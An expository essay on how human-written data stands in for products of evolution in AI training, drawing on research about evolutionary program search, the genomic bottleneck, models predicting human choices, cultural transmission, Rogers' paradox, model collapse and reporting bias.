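Researchers have also kept the evolutionary loop and changed the language model. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, ran with Gemini models and with a smaller, weaker open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. The two versions scored almost identically when packing 26 circles into a square, at 2.63597 and 2.63598. The Gemini version did better when fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger one, at 3.938 against 4.028, where lower is better. Both models had learned from large amounts of human code, so the comparison doesn't show how the search would perform without human data.

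*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tests the effect of adding more human knowledge during the search. Its system, DeepEvolve, looks up relevant research before proposing changes. On a molecular prediction task, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.797 without this step and to 0.815 with it. On a circle-packing task, the best score was 2.735 without it and 2.981 with it. The language model alone evidently lacked some useful information from the literature, or at least could not retrieve it when needed.

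Human-like proposals can also narrow a search. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) had a language model modify a program repeatedly, without any selection. In one example, the model was soon alternating between two programs. Random edits are usually worse, but they aren't biased toward familiar code as the model's edits are. FunSearch's separate populations are one way to preserve variety.

The gains may come partly from the model and partly from the evolutionary loop around it, and published results often don't separate the two. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for $28, using one model call per round and no database of earlier programs. In *CodeEvolve*, by contrast, a simpler baseline needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system on the 26-circle problem. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-improving systems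 for recommendation and ranking, which found that no developers had compared their system with a random search on the same budget. It also cites evidence that the ranking of search strategies can reverse when the budget changes, so a saving measured after a thousand attempts may be quite different after a million.

Human input to these searches includes more than the model's training data. AlphaEvolve's users write the problem statement and a starting program, and they usually also supply the test. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what the system was rewarded for. A comparison that changes only the language model leaves all of this human work in place.

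### From one task to intelligence as a whole

For a single task, a natural measure of how much human data shortens the search is the number of attempts needed without the data divided by the number needed with it to reach the same performance. If the search without human data never succeeds, as in OpenAI's *Minecraft* experiment, the experiment gives only a lower limit on this ratio. The ratio also leaves out the resources used in pretraining, although developers can spread these over every task for which they use the model.

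No such ratio applies to the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP. Most of that computation went into finding a design for an animal that can learn, and the experiments don't repeat that search. People had already designed the architecture and learning algorithm of OpenAI's randomly initialized network, and had written the code that the random editor changed. Even DreamerV3, which had no human recordings, received a point for each of 12 items that people knew would lead to a diamond, while natural selection had no comparable list of steps toward intelligence.

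## Which products of evolution human data carries

What human data can add to a network that people designed depends on which product of evolution is in question:

- **A learning algorithm and brain wiring.** Animals are born with brains that can learn from experience.
- **Perception and movement.** Many animals can see and walk soon after birth.
- **Drives and emotions.** Hunger, fear and curiosity lead animals to pursue some things and avoid others.
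- **The capacity for culture.** People learn from one another and pass on what they have learned.

Text might contain a product of evolution directly, or it might contain enough of that product's effects for a model to infer it. If it contains neither, engineers have to supply a substitute.

### Pretraining as "crappy evolution"

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, compares pretraining with evolution in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) because both provide a starting point for later learning. His example is a baby zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. If it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained RL system does, it could not run so soon, so its DNA must already specify much of the skill. Karpathy thinks that a lot of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing.

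A new neural network with billions of parameters also needs a better start than random behavior. Nobody is going to rerun evolution to provide one, but internet documents contain enough information to set the parameters to something useful, and RL can continue from there. Karpathy therefore calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". In his view it produces "ghosts", imperfect replicas distilled from human documents, rather than artificial animals. Further training might make them more like animals, or they might stay as different as planes are from birds.

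In *AGI is still a decade away*, a podcast interview with Karpathy later that month, Dwarkesh Patel replied that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, not really knowledge itself, whereas pretraining puts knowledge into the model. One of his reasons was that everything evolution has produced must pass through an animal's DNA, which is too small to describe every synapse (connection between neurons).

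### What fits in a genome

Patel put human DNA at three gigabytes, which is about right if each letter takes up a byte. But DNA has only four letters, so 2 bits per letter are enough:

3.1 billion letters × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Storing one bit about each, such as whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, would take 12.5 terabytes, or 16,000 times the capacity of the genome. Recording which of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons each synapse leads to would take about 36 bits per synapse, or 450 terabytes in total. A language model has no such bottleneck, because developers can copy all of its parameters exactly. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, for example, takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

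The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in 2019. The genome can't list the brain's connections, so it has to encode rules for growing them, such as a rule that cells of one type connect to nearby cells of another. One such rule can set up millions of synapses. Zador argued that animals are still born with much useful structure, and that the need for compact rules may even favor wiring that works in many situations.

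By this arithmetic, a person can't inherit a finished brain but could still inherit knowledge. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection to Patel in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, arguing that evolution provides a lot of knowledge, or the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits. The genome's 775 megabytes would hold about 130 million words of plain text. But much of the genome has no known function, and the rest has to build a whole body as well as a brain.

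Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope, who both write about AI safety, think pretraining is the wrong stage of AI development to compare with evolution. Byrnes compares evolution to a search over network architectures, training settings and reward functions. In his 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues against predicting a sudden jump in AI abilities from human evolution. He describes learning within a lifetime as nested inside natural selection across generations. A brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. In most species, what the animal learned is lost when it dies, and natural selection then slightly changes the mix of genes in the next generation. Language model developers instead spend most of their computation on one large network and keep what it learns.

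If Byrnes and Pope are right, AI research is the closest equivalent of evolution's search. People found the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, by inventing and testing designs, so language models didn't have to learn it from text. On this view, human data mainly replaces what a person would learn in a lifetime. But a person learns from far less text than a language model does, so pretraining may also have to make up for something that people inherit.

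### The learning algorithm

Human text doesn't contain the brain's learning algorithm, because nobody knows what it is. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, and there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. Byrnes thinks this algorithm is the main source of human intelligence and that language models lack it. Language models instead use transformers and gradient descent, which engineers supplied.

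Training on text can nevertheless give a model ways of learning. Karpathy told Patel that pretraining fills a model with knowledge and, separately, builds internal algorithms for solving problems. His main example was in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its input without changing its parameters. For instance, if the input lists pairs of numbers that lie on a straight line, followed by the first number of another pair, a network trained on many such sequences can work out the line and supply the missing number. Karpathy recalled research suggesting that such networks do this with something similar to gradient descent.

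Patel suggested that the comparison with evolution might still hold, because a process that produces a better learner is similar to finding a learning algorithm. Karpathy thinks models rely too heavily on what they remember, so he would like to remove much of their knowledge and keep only the ability to think, which he calls the "cognitive core". Mowshowitz doubts that thinking and knowledge can be separated so neatly, because someone who knows very little is also worse at thinking.

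### The data-efficiency gap

By age 10, a child has been exposed to about 100 million tokens of language, or 75 million words, according to *Model Connectomes* (Kotar and Tuckute, 2025). According to Patel, Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 times as many. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion in 2025.

The two totals aren't directly comparable, because a large model also learns medicine, law, programming and dozens of languages, which no 10-year-old knows. Entrants in BabyLM, a competition that limits training text to 100 million words or fewer, have shown that a network can learn a good deal of grammar from a child-sized amount. But a child also sees and touches things and gets answers to questions, none of which a token count includes.

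Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads SSI, discussed why people learn some things quickly in a November 2025 conversation with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. People may inherit useful priors, meaning built-in expectations or structure that reduce how much they have to learn. Sutskever finds this plausible for vision, hearing and locomotion, which have mattered to animals for hundreds of millions of years, but less plausible for mathematics and programming, which are much too recent. Since people also learn both of these from relatively few examples, he suspects that they have a better general learning algorithm.

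That algorithm would still be a product of evolution, but developers might replace it with a better method instead of more data. However, people invented mathematical notation and programming languages, and presumably kept the versions that human brains could handle. Learning them may therefore draw on older abilities, such as those for language and spatial reasoning, which would weaken the argument.

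### Experiments with inherited networks

Kotar and Tuckute tested whether a network can inherit useful structure through a narrow bottleneck. They began with a language model of 124 million parameters and repeated this procedure:

1. Train the network on a large text collection of 4 billion tokens.
2. Remove the 20% of connections with the smallest weights.
3. Set each remaining weight to +0.02 or −0.02, keeping only its sign, and train the next generation from there.

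After six generations, about a quarter of the connections were left. The team used the pattern of these connections and their signs, which it called a connectome, as the starting point for a new network. It then trained this network on a separate collection of only 100 million tokens, about as much language as a child is exposed to.

The sparse network predicted text better than an ordinary dense network trained on the same small collection, and it scored higher on tests of everyday plausibility and general knowledge. A network with equally sparse but random wiring did much worse, so the benefit came from the particular connections rather than from sparsity. In an exploratory test, the team pruned a larger network to 109 million connections and trained it on the small collection. It then predicted text about as well as a dense 124-million-parameter network trained on the large collection,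 which had 40 times as many tokens.

This supports the idea that inherited wiring can replace some experience. But the connectome came from training on text, so the network may have inherited some knowledge of language, which natural selection could not have obtained from books. The bottleneck was also much wider than the one the genome imposes. By a simple count, storing the pattern and signs of 124 million possible connections takes about 16 megabytes, around a fifteenth of the original network's size at 16 bits per parameter. The genome has less than a ten-thousandth of the capacity needed to store even one bit per synapse.

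In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) briefly trained every network in each generation and then scored it. The best networks passed on their weights from before the training, with some random changes, so their offspring did not inherit learned weights. Selection therefore favored networks that learned well, whether or not they could do the task at the start.

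An ordinary network needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach the target on a task of matching plants and animals with their attributes, while a network produced by 4,000 generations of selection needed 148. But without the final training, the evolved networks were no better at the task than when they started. In a separate test, evolved networks kept a pole balanced for about 5 time steps out of 1,000, no better than untrained ones. These results provide at least a small working example of Patel's distinction between inheriting knowledge and inheriting a way to find it.

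The *eLife* reviewers questioned how much the study shows about evolution. One considered it implausible that an animal could inherit a complete set of weights, which the genomic bottleneck prevents. The same reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that were repeatedly trained for a short time and randomly altered, to find out how much selection contributed. Another noted that the method closely resembles existing techniques for training networks to learn quickly. The networks also evolved and learned on the same task, whereas an animal's inheritance has to help with many. Training whole populations for 4,000 generations must have taken far more computation than the roughly 1,450 passes it saved, so such a search saves computation overall only if many later learners reuse the result.

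### Perception and movement

Text describes perception and movement but doesn't supply the skills. A manual can explain how to ride a bicycle, but it doesn't record the signals that keep a rider upright, and most riders couldn't describe them. A model may infer from text that a cup falls when someone lets go of it, or that a sofa won't fit through a narrow door. But to control a hand, it needs data that includes actions, just as Baker and colleagues needed recorded keypresses to use *Minecraft* videos.

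Sutskever believes that people inherit a great deal of their ability to see and move. He recalls being very keen on cars at five and thinks he could probably recognize them well enough to drive, although a child of that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. A teenager can learn to drive in about 10 hours. Robots can also become dexterous after an enormous amount of training in simulation, but he thinks they are nowhere near learning a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person does.

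Engineers therefore supply images, video, simulators and recordings of people operating robots. Some of these are also human data and can carry products of evolution that text leaves out. A recording of someone folding a shirt contains the results of an evolved system for controlling hands, even though neither the person nor the engineer knows how that system works.

### Drives and emotions

Sutskever told Patel about a man he had once read about, who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and did fine on tests and small puzzles, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever was recalling the case from memory, so it is more an illustration than evidence. He takes it to suggest that emotions partly serve as a value function, which in RL estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. For example,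 a chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows that something went wrong before the game ends.

Sutskever thinks evolution may have hardcoded an important part of the human value function. Most human emotions come from mammal ancestors and are fairly simple. Their simplicity may be why they are useful in so many situations, although hunger is a poor guide for people surrounded by food. If emotions are that simple, people might be able to write them down. Patel wondered whether pretraining already supplies something similar. Sutskever said it could, but that this wasn't obvious.

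Text contains a lot of evidence about what people want, but a model can learn from it without having the same wants. Novels, advice columns and complaints to landlords describe desires and what people did about them, and a model has to keep track of those people's motives to predict such text well. It can predict what a hungry person will do without needing food itself. Pretraining rewards accurate predictions equally, whether the person described is hungry or has just eaten. Developers supply the substitute for drives when they choose what to reward in later training.

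### Predicting human choices

Psychology experiments can measure how much a text-trained model has inferred about human behavior. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 160 such experiments in a dataset called Psych-101, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Many of the tasks involve learning which option pays best or deciding whether to take a gamble. The team wrote out each session as text and had a version of Llama 3 predict what each participant would do next. They then trained it further on most of the participants' choices, leaving the original parameters unchanged and adding 0.15% as many new ones. They called the resulting model Centaur.

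The score is the same kind of loss as in next-token prediction, with natural logarithms, so lower is better:

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the person's actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained on text only | 0.58 | 56% |
| Psychologists' models, one for each type of experiment | 0.56 | 57% |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |

Without any extra training on experiments, Llama predicted people's choices almost as well as specialized models. Centaur improved on Llama with only a small addition, which suggests that Llama already had much of what the task required. Centaur also did better than Llama in experiments outside Centaur's training data, including one on logical reasoning, a subject the team had deliberately left out.

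Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison puts the psychologists' models at a disadvantage, because researchers usually fit such models to each participant separately. A good score also doesn't require much understanding of the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well, and it still beat the specialized models on all four. It also beat them when the instructions told it to output the letter J every time, which should have ruined its predictions if it had obeyed. Given only the list of previous choices, it still beat them on two tasks.

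Centaur predicted better with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent. But people's choices follow patterns, such as a tendency to repeat their last choice, and a model can use these patterns without information about what the participant is trying to do. This is a version of the copycat problem in imitation learning.

Namazova and colleagues therefore let the model make its own choices. In one task, one of two options paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through they swapped. Someone learning from the rewards will soon switch. Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it never did. Llama predicted individual choices less accurately than Centaur but behaved more like a normal learner when it made its own choices. On a card-sorting test, which was not in its training data, Centaur made considerably more errors than people do.

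The evidence conflicts on how closely Centaur matches people in a task that tests whether people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people did, 54.1 points against 52.8, and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that its choices didn't change with the number of turns in the way people's do. The second comparison is more demanding, because average scores can match even when the behavior behind them doesn't.

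Other critics object to treating Centaur as a model of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) argues that it is a step toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers's team found that Centaur differed considerably from people in short-term memory and reaction times. Centaur also has little to do with the bodily skills that evolution produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) credits it with quantitative, reasoning and verbal abilities but no visual, spatial, sensory or motor ones. Text still carries many regularities in human choices, since a model can infer them from it, but the criticism shows that a model can do so without acquiring the process that produces them.

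### What later training removes

Some of these human regularities weaken when developers turn a base model into an assistant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models on Psych-201, a larger dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,000 people. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people's responses better than the version with further training.

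The differences were small. Training to follow instructions worsened the predictions by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and training to reason worsened them by 0.14. But the gap has been growing. For instruction-following models in Alibaba's Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases and shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. A base model's training favors predicting that Tom will forget to carry the one and write 75, while an assistant has been rewarded for answering 85. Further training need not have this effect. Developers trained Centaur to match people rather than to be correct, and it predicted human behavior better than its base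 model, even on new tasks.

Developers usually want correct answers, so they have little reason to preserve every human tendency a model picks up in pretraining. If some of those tendencies help people learn and decide, training for correct answers could remove them along with the mistakes. The experiments measure only how much less the models resemble people, not whether they also lost useful abilities.

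### The capacity for culture

Children watch other people, ask questions and care about what others think of them. These habits help them learn from people who know more, and evolution had to produce the brains that make this possible. A language model can learn from a library of text without these habits, because pretraining works whether or not the model tends to imitate.

Karpathy points out that animals don't learn this way. They may watch a demonstration, but nobody sets their actions to the correct ones, except perhaps when a parent guides a child's hand with a spoon. Next-token training is therefore an engineered substitute for the human capacity to learn from others, and it is a more direct way to absorb large amounts of text.

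Training on human text is valuable because it lets a model start from what many generations of people worked out and passed on, even though their genes contain none of it. Pope estimates that if people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution does. The estimate relies on the large assumption that each brain update is worth at least as much as a generation of natural selection.

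## Human text as the product of cultural accumulation

Culture can accumulate information this quickly because people also search. Someone tries a new way to store grain or set a broken bone, others copy it if it seems to work, and a few of them change it again. A useful idea can reach strangers within days, whereas a useful gene spreads only through an animal's descendants. Much of what people have written down, from recipes to proofs, came from this search.

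### The ratchet

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared cumulative culture to a ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way. Invention turns the wheel, and faithful copying keeps it from slipping back before the next improvement. Chimpanzees also invent ways of using tools, but in Tomasello's account they don't copy one another closely enough for improvements to build up.

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, argue that people can live in so many environments because they accumulate knowledge over generations. Nobody could work out alone everything needed to survive in the Arctic or the Amazon. One of Henrich's examples is bitter manioc, a starchy root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fiber, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, and let the fiber and starch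 sit for two more days before baking them. Only boiling the roots removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but it can leave enough cyanide to harm people over many years.

A cook who took this shortcut would save a lot of work and notice nothing wrong. If she fell ill years later, she would have little reason to blame the manioc. She is therefore better off copying the whole procedure, even if she doesn't know what each step is for. When the Portuguese took manioc from South America to Africa, they didn't bring the processing methods with it, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of Africa.

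Finding the procedure must have taken many attempts over generations, some of them harmful. Someone who learns it from her mother can use it without repeating the failed attempts or understanding the chemistry. People seem inclined to copy this way. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, describe "overimitation", in which children and adults reproduce every detail of a sequence of actions, including steps that do nothing. Copying everything makes transmission more reliable, but a copier who doesn't know why a method works can't easily adapt it. A cook who moved somewhere with a less toxic variety of manioc might keep doing days of unnecessary work.

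The ratchet can also slip. In a mathematical model that Henrich published in 2004, N people each try to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or insight. If α is the typical shortfall and β measures how much the attempts vary, the highest skill in the population changes in each generation by an average of

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

With α = 7 and β = 1, a population of 5,000 improves by about 2.1 per generation, while one of 200 declines by about 1.1. A population of about 615 breaks even. A larger population makes more attempts, so its best one is likely to be better, just as a search usually does better with more candidates. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians apparently lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia, but other researchers dispute this explanation.

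### Language models as cultural technologies

Yiu and colleagues class language models with writing, print and libraries as cultural technologies, which help people use what others have found out. They think finding out something new requires contact with the world, as when a child tests a toy or a scientist runs an experiment. They argue that nothing in next-token training is designed to do this, because the model gets feedback on whether it predicted the text, not on whether the text was true.

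They accept that copying allows some novelty. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. They regard this as interpolation within existing knowledge, and use "innovation" only for solutions that go well beyond it.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues extend the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. A price summarizes what many buyers and sellers know, leaving out most of the detail, and a language model similarly summarizes a huge body of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is, in effect, drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues consider it a mistake to treat such models as intelligent agents, and they don't expect more data and computation to change that. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell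 and Cosma Shalizi, who also worked on the 2025 paper, still called it a category error to see models as agents in the making.

### Can language models find new uses for objects?

Yiu and colleagues tested their view with problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a teapot with a round bottom, which would work; and a stove. GPT-4 chose the useful object 75.9% of the time, compared with 85.2% for children aged 3 to 7 and 95.7% for adults. When asked which object goes best with a compass, GPT-4 scored 83.3%, almost the same as adults. The other language models did worse on both questions. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

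Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that the children were further behind the adults than GPT-4 was behind the children, yet nobody concluded that children can't innovate. They wrote 20 new problems, each with an extra misleading option. When told to evaluate each object before choosing, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 86.0%, which was not statistically significantly different from people's 88.2%. For example, GPT-4o identified that a swimming cap can carry water, which GPT-3.5 usually missed. But while 80% of people chose a ruler to cut a cucumber into cubes, GPT-4o rarely did, perhaps because knowing that a ruler is thin and hard enough takes some experience of handling one. With nine options and no instruction to evaluate each, GPT-4o scored 71.0% and people scored 79.1%.

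Language models still have trouble with harder versions. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave ten models about 14,000 household problems, with descriptions of the parts of every available object. On average, the models chose the intended object 51% of the time, but chose both the intended object and the intended part only 19% of the time. GPT-5.2, which scored 52% and 18%, had generated the problems and the intended answers, so some answers marked wrong may be reasonable alternatives. The study also compared only language models, so it doesn't establish that people would do better.

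Yiu and colleagues' other test used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts the right block or combination of blocks on it. Four-year-olds figured out how it worked by trying things, but early language models failed to find the rule from written descriptions of what the children had done.

A newer model did much better on a similar machine. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), adults and language models chose their own tests on four objects, two of which affected the machine. They then had to identify those two objects and say whether either one was enough or the machine needed both.

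| | Either object works | Both objects needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |

When the machine needed both objects, GPT-5 used about as many tests in its successful attempts as adults did (10.4 versus 11.2). Samiei and colleagues emphasize that the models generally did worse than the "top" human performers on this version, but they defined that group as people who got everything right. The experiment included no children.

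The best models no longer clearly fail these tests, but passing is harder to interpret than failing. Yiu and colleagues reasoned that if a system trained only on text acquires an ability, people could also acquire it through transmission. Text contains many accounts of improvised tools and controlled experiments, and some of the early models cited published blicket studies in their answers. A model could learn from such accounts how to match an object's properties to a job, or how to change one thing at a time. A model that did so would be applying an inherited method to a new problem, which is also how people often innovate. GPT-5's developers trained it with RL as well, so its success can't be credited to text alone.

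The cultural-technology view is more convincing about pretraining than about some systems that contain a language model. FunSearch's scoring program, for example, gave it the kind of contact with something outside the text that Yiu and colleagues consider necessary for innovation. Later systems have made much larger discoveries.

### Rogers' paradox

Copying is useful only while someone else keeps finding things out. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this in 1988 with a simple model in which the best behavior changes with probability u in each generation. People who learn for themselves always find the current best behavior, which is worth 1, but learning loses them c, so they end up with 1 − c. Copiers avoid this loss, but they are right only if the person they copied was right and the best behavior hasn't changed since.

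When copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who have just learned something, so they do better than the learners. As copying spreads, they increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be out of date. The spread stops when copiers and learners do equally well. Everyone then gets 1 − c on average, the same as if nobody copied. This result is called Rogers' paradox because copying is an easier way to learn, yet its spread leaves the population no better off.

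Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, applies the idea to people who can ask a language model instead of finding out for themselves. Developers train the next model on what these people write, so the model's accuracy depends on how many of them still investigate. If copying itself introduces no errors and all the training text comes from people, the share who investigate settles at

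u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u))

Suppose investigating a fact takes effort equal to 30% of the benefit of being right, and 5% of facts change between one model and the next. About 12% of people then keep investigating, and the model is right 70% of the time. If models write 30% of the training text, the share of people investigating has to rise to about 18% to keep the model that accurate.

The paradox is less severe under more realistic assumptions. When Le lets the payoff lost by finding out vary from person to person, between 0 and 0.6, the average payoff is 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the language model. The people who find it hardest to learn for themselves gain the most. If everyone loses 0.3 by investigating, but can check an answer for a loss of 0.05 and investigate only when it's wrong, the average payoff rises to 0.93. These figures come from equations and simulations, not from observing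 real users. But easy checking, such as a cook tasting a new recipe without inventing it, is a plausible reason why human culture has made people better off despite Rogers' argument.

### Model collapse

Language models now write some of the text on the internet, so later models may partly copy earlier ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that repeated copying makes models lose information about the original data, starting with the rare cases. They call this model collapse.

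When a language model trains on another model's output, sampling alone can eliminate rare words. If a word makes up a fraction q of the first model's output and the next model trains on M words of that output, the chance that the word never appears is (1 − q)^M. This is about 37% for a word expected to appear once. If the next model learns only from that sample, it can't recover the missing word, and other rare words will disappear in the next round. Models that can't represent the data exactly, or don't learn it perfectly, add further errors.

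Shumailov and colleagues showed the decline in OPT-125m, a small Meta model, by repeatedly fine-tuning it on text the previous version had generated from Wikipedia passages. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

In these experiments, generated text replaced most or all of the human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when each round of generated text was added to the human text and all earlier generated text. Accumulating text this way is probably closer to what happens in practice, because developers have no reason to delete the human text they already have.

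Le treats collapse as a case of cultural transmission, in which a chain of models loses rare words much as Henrich's small populations lose difficult skills. One experiment used very simple language models that predict each word from the two before it. The first learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later one from a mixture of the previous model's output and fresh passages from the book. After 12 generations, the training text retained these shares of its original rare-word vocabulary:

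| Training text in each generation | Rare words retained |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% |
| All earlier text kept | 100% |

The 10% of fresh text alone would have covered only 15% of the rare words. Copying preserved many of the others, and fresh text kept restoring some that had disappeared. A calculation based only on random sampling of word frequencies predicted every result to within 3 percentage points.

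Copies can also be accurate but outdated, as in Rogers' model. Le trained OPT-125m on statements about where 2,000 fictional people lived, with 30% fresh text in each generation. When nobody moved, models that continued from their predecessor's parameters got 65% of the addresses right. When 40% of the people moved between generations, accuracy fell to 28%, and the models gave a former address for another 21% of people. Keeping all the old text prevents rare words from disappearing, but the old text doesn't contain people's new addresses.

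*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examined how grammar changes when language models are trained on model-generated text. LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B produced 50,000 passages in each of 10 generations, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on each batch. In LLaMA-2's output, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of their original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions were among the constructions lost early. Rare irregular verbs also became regular. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" mostly survived. The pattern closely matched published data on how people regularize language.

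Selecting which passages to copy can slow the decline or speed it up. Guo and colleagues measured how consistently similar meanings took similar grammatical forms. Human writing scored 0.43. By the end of the copying chain, the score was 0.31 without filtering, 0.33 when a random 70% of passages was kept, and 0.48 when the 70% kept were those that worked best for answering questions, checking consistency and writing summaries. Le kept the half of OPT-125m's output that the model itself considered most likely. Only 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% when a random half was kept. Le's filter favored whatever was already common, while Guo and colleagues scored passages with a separate, larger model outside the copying chain.

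## What human-written text leaves out about thinking

When people write, they leave out most of their failed attempts, much of what readers already know, and skills they can't put into words. A language model may be able to fill some of these gaps from clues elsewhere in the text.

### Dead ends

A published proof goes from its assumptions to its conclusion without showing failed attempts. The mathematician who found it may have spent months on other approaches and learned something from each failure, but readers don't need that history to check the proof. A model trained on finished proofs therefore gets many examples of correct steps and very few of someone realizing that a step leads nowhere.

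Failures that nobody wrote down are hard to count. In 2014, Annie Franco and colleagues counted them for a small part of social science, using a US research program's record of the survey experiments it had run. Among the 221 experiments they traced, researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of those that found no effect, but they wrote up nearly all of those with strong results.

Some text does preserve thinking in progress, including dead ends, though these are much rarer in text than in life. On math forums, people post half-finished solutions and correct one another, and programmers often describe what they tried before they fixed a bug.

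### Reporting bias

Ordinary events are also rarer in text than in life. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called this mismatch reporting bias and measured it in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million times. People wrote "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". The mismatch is especially large for accidents:

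| | Crashes in the US in 2006 | Mentions in the text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The text also mentions crashes from other years and countries, so the last column is useful only for comparing the rows.

Gordon and Van Durme say the bias arises because people don't bother to say what others already know and prefer to talk about what is interesting. But text can still imply obvious facts that it doesn't state. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs.

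Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested whether three early language models had picked up such clues. They compared the probabilities the models gave various actions with how often people perform them. For some common actions, such as eating and blinking, the models were more accurate than a simple word count. But they exaggerated rare events, such as dying, even more than the text did. BERT was trained partly on Wikipedia, which has many biographies of dead people. On a standard measure of mismatch, where 0 is perfect, the word count scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77.

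Judging a model's knowledge by how often it predicts each word is slightly unfair. Next-token training teaches a model how often words appear, so even a perfect model of web pages would predict "murdered" more often than "breathed". It could still have learned from a biology textbook how often people breathe, and answer correctly when asked.

The bias may matter more for skills that take many examples to learn. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examines models that connect images with text. Someone captioning a photo will usually write "a cat and a dog", not "a cat to the left of a dog". Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, describe where things are relative to one another, while 3.2% contain the word "black".

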